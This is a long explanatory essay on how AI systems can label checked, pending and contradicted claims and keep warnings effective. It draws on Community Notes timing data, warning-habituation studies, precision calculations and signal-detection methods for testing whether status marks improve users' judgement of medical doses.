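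Writing and rating notes both take time. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before the ratings produced a verdict. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86%. But people still do the rating. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) found no significant difference in median time to a verdict between AI notes (6.0 hours) and human ones (6.3 hours).

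An AI company that sends doubtful claims to human reviewers could run into the same bottleneck, because faster models would add claims to the queue without speeding up the review.

Reusing finished checks could remove some of the wait. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky. For 47.8% of the 916 matching posts, the note already existed when the post appeared, so there would have been no delay. However, when a program matched notes to posts, only 72.6% of its matches were right. An AI company could similarly store its checks of common dosage claims, but a loose match might apply the check of a daily maximum to a claim about a single dose.

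Unlike a post on X, an AI answer usually has one reader, and a program may check it in seconds. But in both cases, it matters whether the check finishes before the reader leaves. A patient who leaves after ten seconds misses the result of a 20-second check, just as most people who repost a misleading post on X miss a note that takes 18 hours.

### When "pending" should expire

Most notes keep the "Needs More Ratings" status permanently, although it sounds temporary. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of the notes with this status in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for becoming helpful. These notes therefore had too few ratings, whether or not contributors disagreed about them.

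A pending mark needs a time limit, which a company can set from its own records of how long checks take. Suppose that 90% of checks finish within 30 seconds, 2% finish later and 8% never finish. At the start, a pending claim has a 92% chance of getting a result. After 30 seconds, 10% of claims are still pending and only one in five of those will ever get a result, so the word "pending" is now misleading, even though the check may still be running.

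When the time limit passes, the mark beside claim 9 should change to the wording for a failed check. The checker can continue in the background and update the claim if it succeeds. The interface should store the time limit with the mark, so that "pending" expires even if the checker crashes without reporting a failure.

The main AI note writer on X, which Miller and colleagues describe, has rules for when to retry and when to stop. If it first looked at a post soon after publication, it can try again after 45 minutes. If it has proposed a note that is not yet helpful, it considers revising the note after one hour and again after three. Once a note has at least three ratings, the program can delete it if it seems unlikely to succeed based on those ratings. These rules are meant to save raters' time, not to inform readers, but an AI checker could also make a few scheduled retries and then stop.

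If a person will do the check, the label should give a deadline and instructions to follow until then, such as "A pharmacist will review this by 6 p.m. tomorrow. Do not combine the drugs before then without asking your own pharmacist." A company that can't meet such a deadline should label the answer "not checked".

### Telling readers that something has changed

The result of a check can change even after the check is finished. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that had become visible between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and political posts were more likely to disappear. Once visible, notes attracted more ratings, including more negative ones from people who usually disagreed with the note's writer. AI checkers are not subject to such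 ratings, but their results may also change if a new edition of a drug reference comes out or a pharmacist overrules the program.

The display should therefore keep a short history, such as "Supported at 2:05 p.m. Contradicted at 4:30 p.m. after a pharmacist's review." If the system silently replaces the dose, a patient who returns to the answer may think she misremembered it, and one who copied the old dose may never learn that it changed. Deleting a post stops it spreading, but it also means that people who believed it can no longer go back and find the correction. In the University of Giessen study, 17.3% of posts with visible notes were later deleted, compared with 9.8% of those without.

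The company should notify readers more actively when the error could do more harm. A corrected release date can wait until someone reopens the conversation, but a corrected dose justifies a message to everyone who saw the old one, with the right figure in the first line. The company can't reach people who use the chatbot without an account after they leave. If the 600 people who leave early had no accounts, a later correction would miss all of them, so the company should hold the dose until the check ends for users without accounts.

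## Keeping warnings rare enough to be noticed

A patient may delete a message about a corrected dose without opening it if the same company has already sent her a dozen messages about film dates. People ignore warnings for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Why the patient ignores the red mark on the maintenance dose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She has seen so many red marks that she barely notices another | Show fewer marks, or vary how they look |
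| Learned distrust | She notices it, but recent red marks turned out to be wrong | Flag fewer correct claims |
| Reasonable refusal | She thinks it may be right, but checking would take more time than the risk seems to justify | Make checking quicker, or warn only about serious risks |

The company's usage records would look the same in all three cases.

### How attention fades

People start getting used to a repeated warning almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used fMRI to measure brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time, held attention better.

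*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 15 people over five days with fMRI and eye tracking. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline. Participants saw 260 images a day, far more than anyone would in ordinary life.

The same paper therefore reports a field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday for three weeks, they downloaded and ranked apps from what they believed was an independent app store. A screen before each download listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The students saw about five permission screens a day, and 37% of the screens listed a risky permission.

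At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose screen always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose screen kept changing rejected 76%. The changing design prevented about two-thirds of the decline, so habituation probably caused much of it. Some students may also have noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, which would be closer to learned distrust than to habituation.

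### Designs that force attention

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested whether an interface can make people read a message they have learned to ignore. They asked 872 people to dismiss the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. Partway through, an unimportant line of text in the box changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

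Only 14% of people shown an ordinary dialog box followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Highlighting the instruction made almost no difference (15%). Other designs blocked the "Yes" button until the text had finished appearing, a delay had passed, or the user had swiped across the text or retyped it. With these designs, between 44% and 74% followed the instruction the first time.

A year later, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, added groups who had seen the box fewer times. The share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with more repetition of the ordinary box, but did not fall with two designs that made people interact with the text.

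Forcing people to notice a warning can also make them refuse harmless requests, as another experiment in the 2013 paper shows. People trying to play an online game saw a request for access to their computer. With an ordinary dialog box, 51% granted access to all their files and 57% granted a harmless request to store a cookie. When people had to retype the permission first, those figures fell to 7% and 23%. The retyping groups had about 30 people each, so these figures are rough. A patient who had to retype every flagged dose might similarly give up on some correct ones.

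### Warnings that people heed

Real browser users take warnings more seriously than these laboratory results suggest. Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to millions of full-page warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013 for *Alice in Warningland*, the source of the browser figures that Kaiser and colleagues cite. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and phishing sites and 18–23% of Chrome's.

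Users were less cautious about certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that it has reached the right site over a secure connection, than about warnings of malicious sites. They continued past 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Users may have learned to distrust these warnings, because many result from a badly configured website rather than an attack, while warnings about malicious sites are almost always right. But the two kinds of warning also described different dangers in different words, which could also explain the difference.

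The gap between the browsers also has several possible causes. One is that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one site after a warning and visits another nine times despite its warnings. She would ignore 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she behaved the same way in both.

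Within Chrome, people dismissed the most common certificate warning most often and fastest:

| Problem with the certificate | Share of certificate warnings | Continued anyway | About half clicked through within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match the site | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue and recommend that designers estimate how often a new warning will appear before introducing it. They also note that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, whereas a certificate from an untrusted issuer triggers the warning from the first visit.

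Extra steps and links had little effect. Of the Firefox users who took the first two steps to get past a certificate warning, 84% also took the third. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, which is another reason to put the correct dose of labetalol in the warning itself.

### Obeying without understanding

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help people understand the danger, or at least avoid it. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that the new version helped people avoid the danger but not understand it.

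They wrote simpler text, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the other choice behind a link labelled "Advanced". In a field experiment in the summer of 2014, users turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings. The new text alone raised this to 32.1%, but the new text and design together raised it to 58.3%.

A separate survey tested understanding by asking people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. Of those who saw the new text, 49% chose the right answer, that a hacker might read their email, compared with 38% of those who saw the old text. There were only two possible answers, so even people who saw the new text did no better than guessing.

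It may be enough for users to obey a certificate warning without understanding it, but a patient who automatically obeys a mistaken warning on a correct dose might skip a drug she needs. An AI company that measures only how often readers heed its warnings would count her response as a success.

After Google released the redesigned certificate warning to all Chrome users, they turned back at 62% of warnings in the first month and 61% several months later. Most people saw at most one certificate warning a month. The students in the app store experiment saw about five permission screens a day, and their caution faded within three weeks. The two warnings differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that people can keep heeding a warning they see once a month.

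### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Even an accurate warning may take users more time than it saves them. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours dealing with the damage. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. If following the advice takes longer than that, users lose more time to the advice than to the attack, even if the advice works perfectly.

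The same calculation applies to AI answers. If one in 1,000 answers about films contains a mistake that wastes an hour, the expected loss is 3.6 seconds per answer. Checking a film date against a passage isn't worthwhile if it takes 33 seconds, the average in Irons and colleagues' experiment. If one in 100 answers about dosage contains a mistake that leads to ten hours of medical care, the expected loss is six minutes per answer, and a 33-second check is well worth doing. This calculation counts only time, so it understates the case for checking a dose that could injure someone.

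Herley also argued that, as far as he could tell, every certificate warning users saw was a false alarm. But Felt and colleagues describe later warnings that appeared during apparent attacks, including one on Facebook users in Syria. Habitually ignoring warnings can save time on average and still be disastrous for a few people.

### A budget for warnings

A company can estimate how many warnings its readers will see, and how many will be right, before it shows any. Suppose the hypothetical checker, which passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, flags every claim it doesn't pass. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 40 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 true claims. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are right.

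The share of flags that are right is called precision. If f is the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims that the checker catches, and w the share of true claims that it wrongly flags:

precision = c × f / [c × f + w × (1 − f)]

The table assumes that errors and flags occur independently.

| Checker | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Ten-claim answers with at least one flag |
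|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of false claims, wrongly flags 10% of true ones | 40 | 95 | 30% | 77% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% | 79% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% | 40% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 30 | 4.75 | 86% | 30% |

Catching every false claim barely improves precision, the share of warnings that are correct, because most warnings are still on true claims. Cutting the share of true claims wrongly flagged from 10% to 1% raises precision from 30% to 81%. The value of a "supported" mark depends mostly on how many false claims the checker passes, so a company needs to measure both kinds of error. With the checker in the first row, 99% of claims marked "supported" would be true, but most warnings would be wrong.

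A checker that catches fewer errors can still help readers avoid more of them if readers heed more of its flags. As an illustration, suppose readers heed 55% of flags from the checker in the first row and 87% from the one in the last row. These are the final and starting rates for the unchanging screen in the app store experiment. Readers would then avoid 22 of the 50 false claims with the first checker and 26 with the last, although the last one catches only 30.

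Better precision alone does not make flags rare. At 81%, four in ten answers would still have one. If one claim in ten concerns something serious, such as a dose or a payment, and the company shows prominent warnings only on those claims, the third checker would produce about five warnings per 100 answers. Someone who reads five answers a day would see one every four days. With the first checker and warnings on every flagged claim, they would see nearly seven a day.

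### Setting the threshold by stakes

Many checkers produce a score, and the company chooses how suspicious a claim must be before the system warns about it. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss that a correct warning prevents and C the cost of a wrong warning. A warning is worthwhile if:

p > C / (C + L)

If failing to flag a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a needless warning, a warning is worth showing when the chance of error is above 1%. The threshold rises to 50% for a film date if missing an error there does no more harm than a needless warning.

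The formula treats each warning separately, though, and a 1% threshold could produce warnings that are nearly all wrong. After a few weeks, the patient might ignore a correct one. The harm counted for a wrong warning therefore has to include the attention and trust it takes away from later ones. For doses with a low but worrying chance of error, running a second check or asking a pharmacist is better than warning the patient straight away.

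### Notices that never go away

A permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes" works like a checker that flags every claim. If 5% of claims are false, its precision is 5%, and it doesn't help readers find the false ones. New users may learn from it that the system is fallible, but users who already know this learn nothing more from seeing it again.

Evidence on AI disclaimers is limited. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not reduce trust in false answers. People may have missed the icon, or may have seen so many similar notices elsewhere that they ignored it. The result does not show how repeated exposure would change their response. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) did measure repeated exposure, but to a pop-up meant to limit scrolling on short-video apps. In their week-long field study of 104 people, the pop-up worked at first but quickly lost its effect.

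Permanent notices may also make people less likely to read more useful warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes research in which people who recognised a warning from a trusted website were less likely to read a similar one on another site. A general disclaimer should therefore look clearly different from a warning that a dose in the answer has been contradicted. Google applied this principle in Chrome by keeping the red background for warnings about malicious and phishing sites and giving the less reliable certificate warning a grey one.

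Like a disclaimer, an "unverified" mark on most sentences does little to show which claims are likely to be false. Suppose 700 of 1,000 claims have the mark and 40 of those are false. A marked claim then has a 5.7% chance of being false, compared with 5% for claims in general. The mark still shows accurately which claims nobody has checked, and a patient reading a medical answer needs to know that. But it should be unobtrusive, like the plain grey outline, so that she can find it when she wants it and otherwise ignore it. If a whole paragraph is unchecked, one label above it can replace the marks on each sentence.

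### When to interrupt

Some interruptions are unnecessary because the system can correct the claim itself. Microsoft's guidelines for security warnings, which Korka and colleagues summarise, advise interrupting people only when they need to be involved and can realistically make a better decision as a result.

Both conditions are most likely to hold just before an action that could cause harm. Reading about a dose causes no harm until the patient acts on it, and an AI assistant that sets reminders or orders medicines can detect some of those actions in advance.

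| What the patient does | What the system shows |
|---|---|
| Reads about side effects | Quiet marks |
| Reads the maintenance dose | The source's dose, with a visible warning that the earlier figure was wrong |
| Asks for a daily reminder to take the wrong dose | A full-page warning with both figures, before the system sets the reminder |
| Orders the painkiller before the check on claim 9 has finished | A message that nobody has checked the combination, with a way to ask a pharmacist |

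This approach fails if the patient reads the dose and takes the drug without telling the system. The warning beside the dose is then her only protection, so it has to be clear even though nothing interrupts her.

Timing may also help. According to the company Pindrop's account of a talk by Vance, he worked with Google's Chrome team on showing warnings at natural breaks, such as the end of a video, and found that people were less likely to ignore them. An AI system could wait until it has finished writing to show a warning, as long as the patient cannot act on the dose in the meantime.

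Changing the design is useful mainly for these interruptions. A small status mark needs to look the same every time, or readers won't learn what it means. Readers can get the meaning of a full-page warning from its text, so the layout or animation can vary while the key words and colour stay the same. The designs that Vance and colleagues tested in the brain-imaging study included a red background, but an AI company could not use red just for variety if it already means "contradicted". Making the patient swipe across the correct dose would probably hold her attention longer than a new animation. It would also take her three or four seconds each time, even after practice, judging by the 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. That delay is reasonable before she orders a medicine, but too long for every claim in an answer.

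## Testing whether a status display improves users' judgement

Most of the evidence on status marks comes from studies of headlines, pictures and browser icons, so an AI company needs to test its own display on its own answers. Asking users how much they trust the answers is not enough, because a score like Li and Aral's, an average of five ratings, rises when people trust answers more, whether those answers are correct or wrong.

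In a better test, the company checks that people understand each mark, measures how well they judge true and false claims, records what they do with the answers, and repeats the measurements over several weeks.

### Checking that people understand the marks

The company shows the marks to people who have had no instructions and asks them what the checker found and what it did not check. They should answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

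Researchers should count opposite mistakes separately, because they can cancel out in an average. Suppose 15% of people think "not checked yet" means a claim is probably false, and another 15% think it means the claim has passed. The average rating for these claims could look right even though 30% of people misunderstood the label.

People can also repeat a definition without understanding it. Asking them to apply it to a new case can reveal this. For example, they could be asked which mark a claim will get if the AI answer copies a misprint from the drug reference. The correct answer is "supported", because the claim matches its source.

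### Telling better judgement from more doubt

Next, people read answers about an invented drug and decide whether they would act on each claim. Every state needs both true and false claims, including false claims that the checker passed and true ones that it marked as contradicted.

The true and false claims should otherwise be alike. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) used a pretest to balance its 20 true and 20 false headlines for familiarity, sensationalism and political slant. Each claim should also appear in different conditions for different people. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) shows why, using a game that teaches players to recognise misinformation by having them spread it. In an earlier study of 1,002 people in India, players told true headlines from false ones better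 after the game, but everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant improvement. The later headlines in the earlier study may have been easier.

Two rates describe the mistakes people make:

overreliance rate = false claims accepted / all false claims

underreliance rate = true claims rejected / all true claims

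A display can lower overreliance just by making people doubt everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, therefore separates sensitivity (d′), how well people tell true claims from false ones, from response bias (c), how ready they are to accept any claim:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of true claims that people accept, and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(95%) is 1.64. A sensitivity of 0 means people accept false claims as often as true ones. A negative bias means they lean towards accepting claims.

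Suppose users judge 80 true and 20 false claims without marks, and similar groups judge the same claims with one of two displays.

| | No marks | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted, out of 80 | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) | 74 (92.5%) |
| False claims accepted, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 14 (70%) | 6 (30%) |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 15 points | 20 points | 62.5 points |
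| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.96 |
| Response bias, c | −1.24 | −0.90 | −0.46 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 78 | 88 |

Design A cuts overreliance from 80% to 70%, but it doesn't improve users' sensitivity, which is their ability to tell true claims from false ones. They accept two fewer false claims but reject four more true ones, so they make two more mistakes overall. That is worthwhile only if acting on a false claim does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a true one. This may be the case for drug doses, but a general warning might have the same effect as Design A. Design B more than doubles sensitivity.

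The gap between the acceptance rates is misleading here because it grows under design A while sensitivity falls slightly. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes the same problem with average ratings. In its model, people equally able to tell true from false had a gap of 1.0 points on a seven-point scale if they used the whole scale, and 2.2 if they gave mostly ones and sevens.

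Higham and colleagues recommend measuring the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They reanalysed ratings from 1,216 people who had played the misinformation game. After playing, people rated both true and fake headlines as less reliable, with a larger drop for the fake ones. The original researchers took this to mean that players had become better at telling true from fake, but the area under the curve rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, which suggests that players had mostly become more doubtful of headlines in general.

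This measure requires ratings, whereas d′ requires only decisions to accept or reject. But d′ also assumes that true and false claims vary equally in how believable they seem, as *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* explains. A test that collects both ratings and decisions can check whether the two measures agree.

Some displays for AI answers have had effects like design A's. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. These changes reduced overreliance, but generally also made people use good advice less. The disclaimer did improve reliance on the logic questions. In some conditions,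 people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice.

To show that a display does more than add doubt, a company also has to show that belief in true claims stays about the same. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is too small to matter. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a real drop. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used equivalence tests for briefings about misinformation. On a seven-point scale, belief in false claims averaged 2.80 with the full briefing and 3.03 with none. Belief in true claims differed by at most 0.014 points, and the margins of error ruled out a change larger than about a quarter of a point.

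Small tests can't reliably distinguish designs as similar as "no marks" and design A. If every judgement came from a different person, the company would need about 290 judgements of false claims per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 70%.

### Comparing confidence with the facts

People can also state how likely they think each claim is to be true. The researchers group claims with similar answers, compare the average answer in each group with the share of claims that were true, and weight the differences by group size:

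calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average stated probabilityₖ − share trueₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of claims in group k and N is the total. Suppose people give 60 claims an average 95% chance of being true, and 54 of them (90%) are true. They give the other 40 an average of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are true. Both groups are off by five points, so the calibration error is five points.

A low calibration error does not prove good judgement. Someone who knows that 80 of the 100 claims are true and answers "80%" every time has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell the true claims from the false ones.

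The calculation is more useful when done separately for each status. If 80% of unchecked claims are true, people who rate them 55% likely to be true on average are reading "not checked" as a warning, while people who rate them 95% likely on average are reading it as approval.

### Testing correct, wrong and missing marks

Random assignment to four groups, all judging the same claims, would show where an improvement comes from.

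| Group | What people see | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | Only the answer | How well people judge without help |
| Correct marks | Marks that match the facts | How much the display helps when the checker is right |
| Wrong marks | Some false claims "supported" and some true ones "contradicted" | Whether people follow a mark despite evidence against it |
| Missing marks | Some marks left out, as in an outage | Whether people take a missing mark as approval |

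The test can reveal blind trust only if some marks are wrong. If every mark is correct, someone who follows the marks without reading the claims gets a perfect score. Even with an imperfect checker, blind trust can look like good judgement. The hypothetical checker from earlier would pass 72 of the 80 true claims and 4 of the 20 false ones, so a user who blindly followed it would make 88 correct decisions, the same as users of design B.

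Suppose design B uses this checker. The six false claims its users accepted might be all four that were wrongly marked "supported" plus two of the other 16, or one of the four plus five of the 16. The total is the same, but in the first case users accepted every false claim marked "supported".

It is sometimes reasonable to follow a wrong mark. If the passage under the mark also contains the wrong dose, the patient has no way to notice the mistake. If the passage gives 200–400 mg but the claim gives 1,000–2,000 mg, she can see that they differ. The test should include both situations and count following the mark as blind trust only in the second.

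Höltervennhoff and colleagues included labelling errors in their study of AI images, because real systems will miss some AI images and mislabel some human-made ones. Automated checkers will likewise miss some wrong answers and flag some correct ones.

Many studies of AI advice, including the one by Bo and colleagues, ask people for an answer and then let them revise it after seeing the advice. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 experiments worked this way. Researchers can then measure how often correct advice fixes a wrong first answer, and how often people keep a right answer despite wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance is impossible to detect if the first answer already agrees with the AI. This method suits logic questions, but most patients have no first answer about the dose of labetalol. Answering first may also make people think harder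 than they would at home. Comparing the four groups avoids both problems.

### A safety display tested with screenshots

*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from China with 200 adults aged 60 or over. Between May and September 2025, participants saw screenshots of two AI answers, one about a travel or service decision and the other about sleep and tiredness. Half saw plain answers. The other half saw the same text with generic source labels, such as "authoritative source A", and a note saying that the answer might be incomplete and recommending that they check authoritative sources and consult professionals.

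| | Plain answers | Labels and note | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify, out of 7 | 4.41 | 4.72 | +0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely, out of 7 | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness, out of 7 | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Comprehension, out of 8 | 6.32 | 6.33 | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.16) |
| Opened source information | 27% | 42% | Odds 1.76 times as high (0.95 to 3.27) |

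People who saw the additions said they were more likely to verify the answers, and there was no clear sign that they understood less. This is useful to know about older users because extra labels could easily confuse them.

The trial cannot show whether users' judgement improved, because neither answer contained false information. Lower trust may have been unnecessary doubt about good advice. Yu and colleagues calculated a "trust calibration index" by putting intention to rely and intention to verify on a common scale, then subtracting the second from the first. The index fell significantly, but it does not measure how closely trust matches accuracy, since someone who doubts every answer would get an excellent score. The researchers also advise caution about the index because the answers contained no errors.

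The main result may also partly reflect the instructions. Participants read a note telling them to check authoritative sources and consult professionals, then answered questions about whether they intended to do so. They could open "source information" only after those questions, and the button led to a brief neutral panel rather than evidence about the answer. The increase in clicks could be due to chance.

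About a third of participants had help from relatives or interviewers, who sometimes read the labels aloud. Among the 134 who completed the survey alone, the increase in intention to verify was 0.22 points and no longer statistically significant. However, significance is harder to reach with fewer people.

The trial added the source labels and the note together, so nobody can tell which mattered. The labels might have raised trust while the note lowered it. A follow-up could use four groups: plain answers, labels only, note only, and both. It would also need to include wrong answers, real sources and a live chatbot.

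### Measuring what people do

Surveys, laboratory tasks and product logs each miss part of what a company needs to know.

Surveys are a poor way to learn when people check AI answers. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 94.7% said they verified AI answers some of the time but not always. These people might check one answer in ten or nine in ten, and they might check film dates but not drug doses. Trust ratings also predict behaviour only roughly. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, trust in the AI that extracted the facts correlated with acceptance of those facts at 0.57, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in acceptance unexplained.

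A laboratory task can compare people's decisions with known facts, provided that they decide before learning the facts. In the second round of ratings by Warren and colleagues, people had already learned them. One drawback of a laboratory task is that it prompts people to be attentive. To make it more realistic, the company could ask them to plan a week of medicine for an imaginary patient with a chatbot's help, without mentioning checking. It could also pay a bonus for a correct plan, as Bo and colleagues did for correct answers.

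Product logs record real decisions, but usually not whether the claims users saw were true. In a medication app, for example, experts could check a random sample of the doses shown to users, and the company could then compare how often people set reminders for right and wrong doses. The logs would still miss a patient who phoned a pharmacist or took the drug without setting a reminder.

A click on a source is especially hard to interpret. The patient may be checking the dose carefully, or she may not understand the label "partly supported". Fewer clicks can mean that she has stopped caring or that the quoted passage has already answered her question. The company can ask a small sample of users why they clicked, and it can randomly give some users a clearer label. If those users click less and make better decisions than users with the original label, many of the clicks under the original label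 probably came from confusion.

Sequences of actions reveal more than single clicks. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study that recorded 77 people using an AI system with planted errors. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading. Some hesitated over false information before accepting it, and a record of final answers would not show that hesitation.

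*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests varying whether the AI's answer is better or worse than what a person would reach alone. A company could run such drills in a simulated service, with volunteers who know that some answers will be wrong, but it must not put wrong doses in answers to real patients.

### Repeating the test over several weeks

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. Users may learn what the marks mean, stop noticing them, or lose faith in the checker after it makes a few mistakes. The company should therefore test the same people on the first day and again after several weeks of normal use, with new claims each time. A randomly chosen group should see no marks throughout the test. Without that group, an improvement in the AI model could be mistaken for a benefit of the display.

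The long test should also include a realistic share of errors. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a 2021 study of fake identity cards, found that people were worse at telling fake cards from genuine ones when fakes were rare than when both were equally common. Security professionals did not do significantly better than other people. A laboratory test in which 20% of claims are false may therefore overstate how well people will spot errors when only 5% are false.

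Rare errors make the test slower. Someone who reads ten claims a day, of which 5% are false, will see about ten false claims in three weeks. The company therefore needs many participants or a longer test. It makes sense to compare designs first in a quick test with a higher share of false claims, then test only the best one under realistic conditions.

### Results that should lead to a redesign

| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
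|---|---|---|
| People say that a "pending" claim is probably false, or has passed | The label is unclear | State what the checker has not yet done |
| Acceptance of true and false claims falls, but sensitivity does not rise | The display only adds doubt | Mark specific errors and show the correct figure |
| People accept wrong claims with a tick despite a contradicting passage | Blind trust in the checker | Make the passage more prominent and name the check |
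| People believe unmarked claims more than the group without marks does | A missing mark looks like approval | Mark unchecked claims |
| Clicks increase, but decisions do not improve | People are confused or cannot use the source | Show the relevant passage beside the claim |
| Sensitivity rises at first and falls within weeks | People have stopped noticing or believing the marks | Reduce the number of warnings, and check how many are wrong |

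The company should set a limit for each problem before it sees the results, with stricter limits for doses than for film dates. It should look at serious errors separately, because a good average can hide them. If people accept a wrong dose more often with a mistaken tick than with no mark, the display is not ready for medical answers, even if people make more correct decisions overall.
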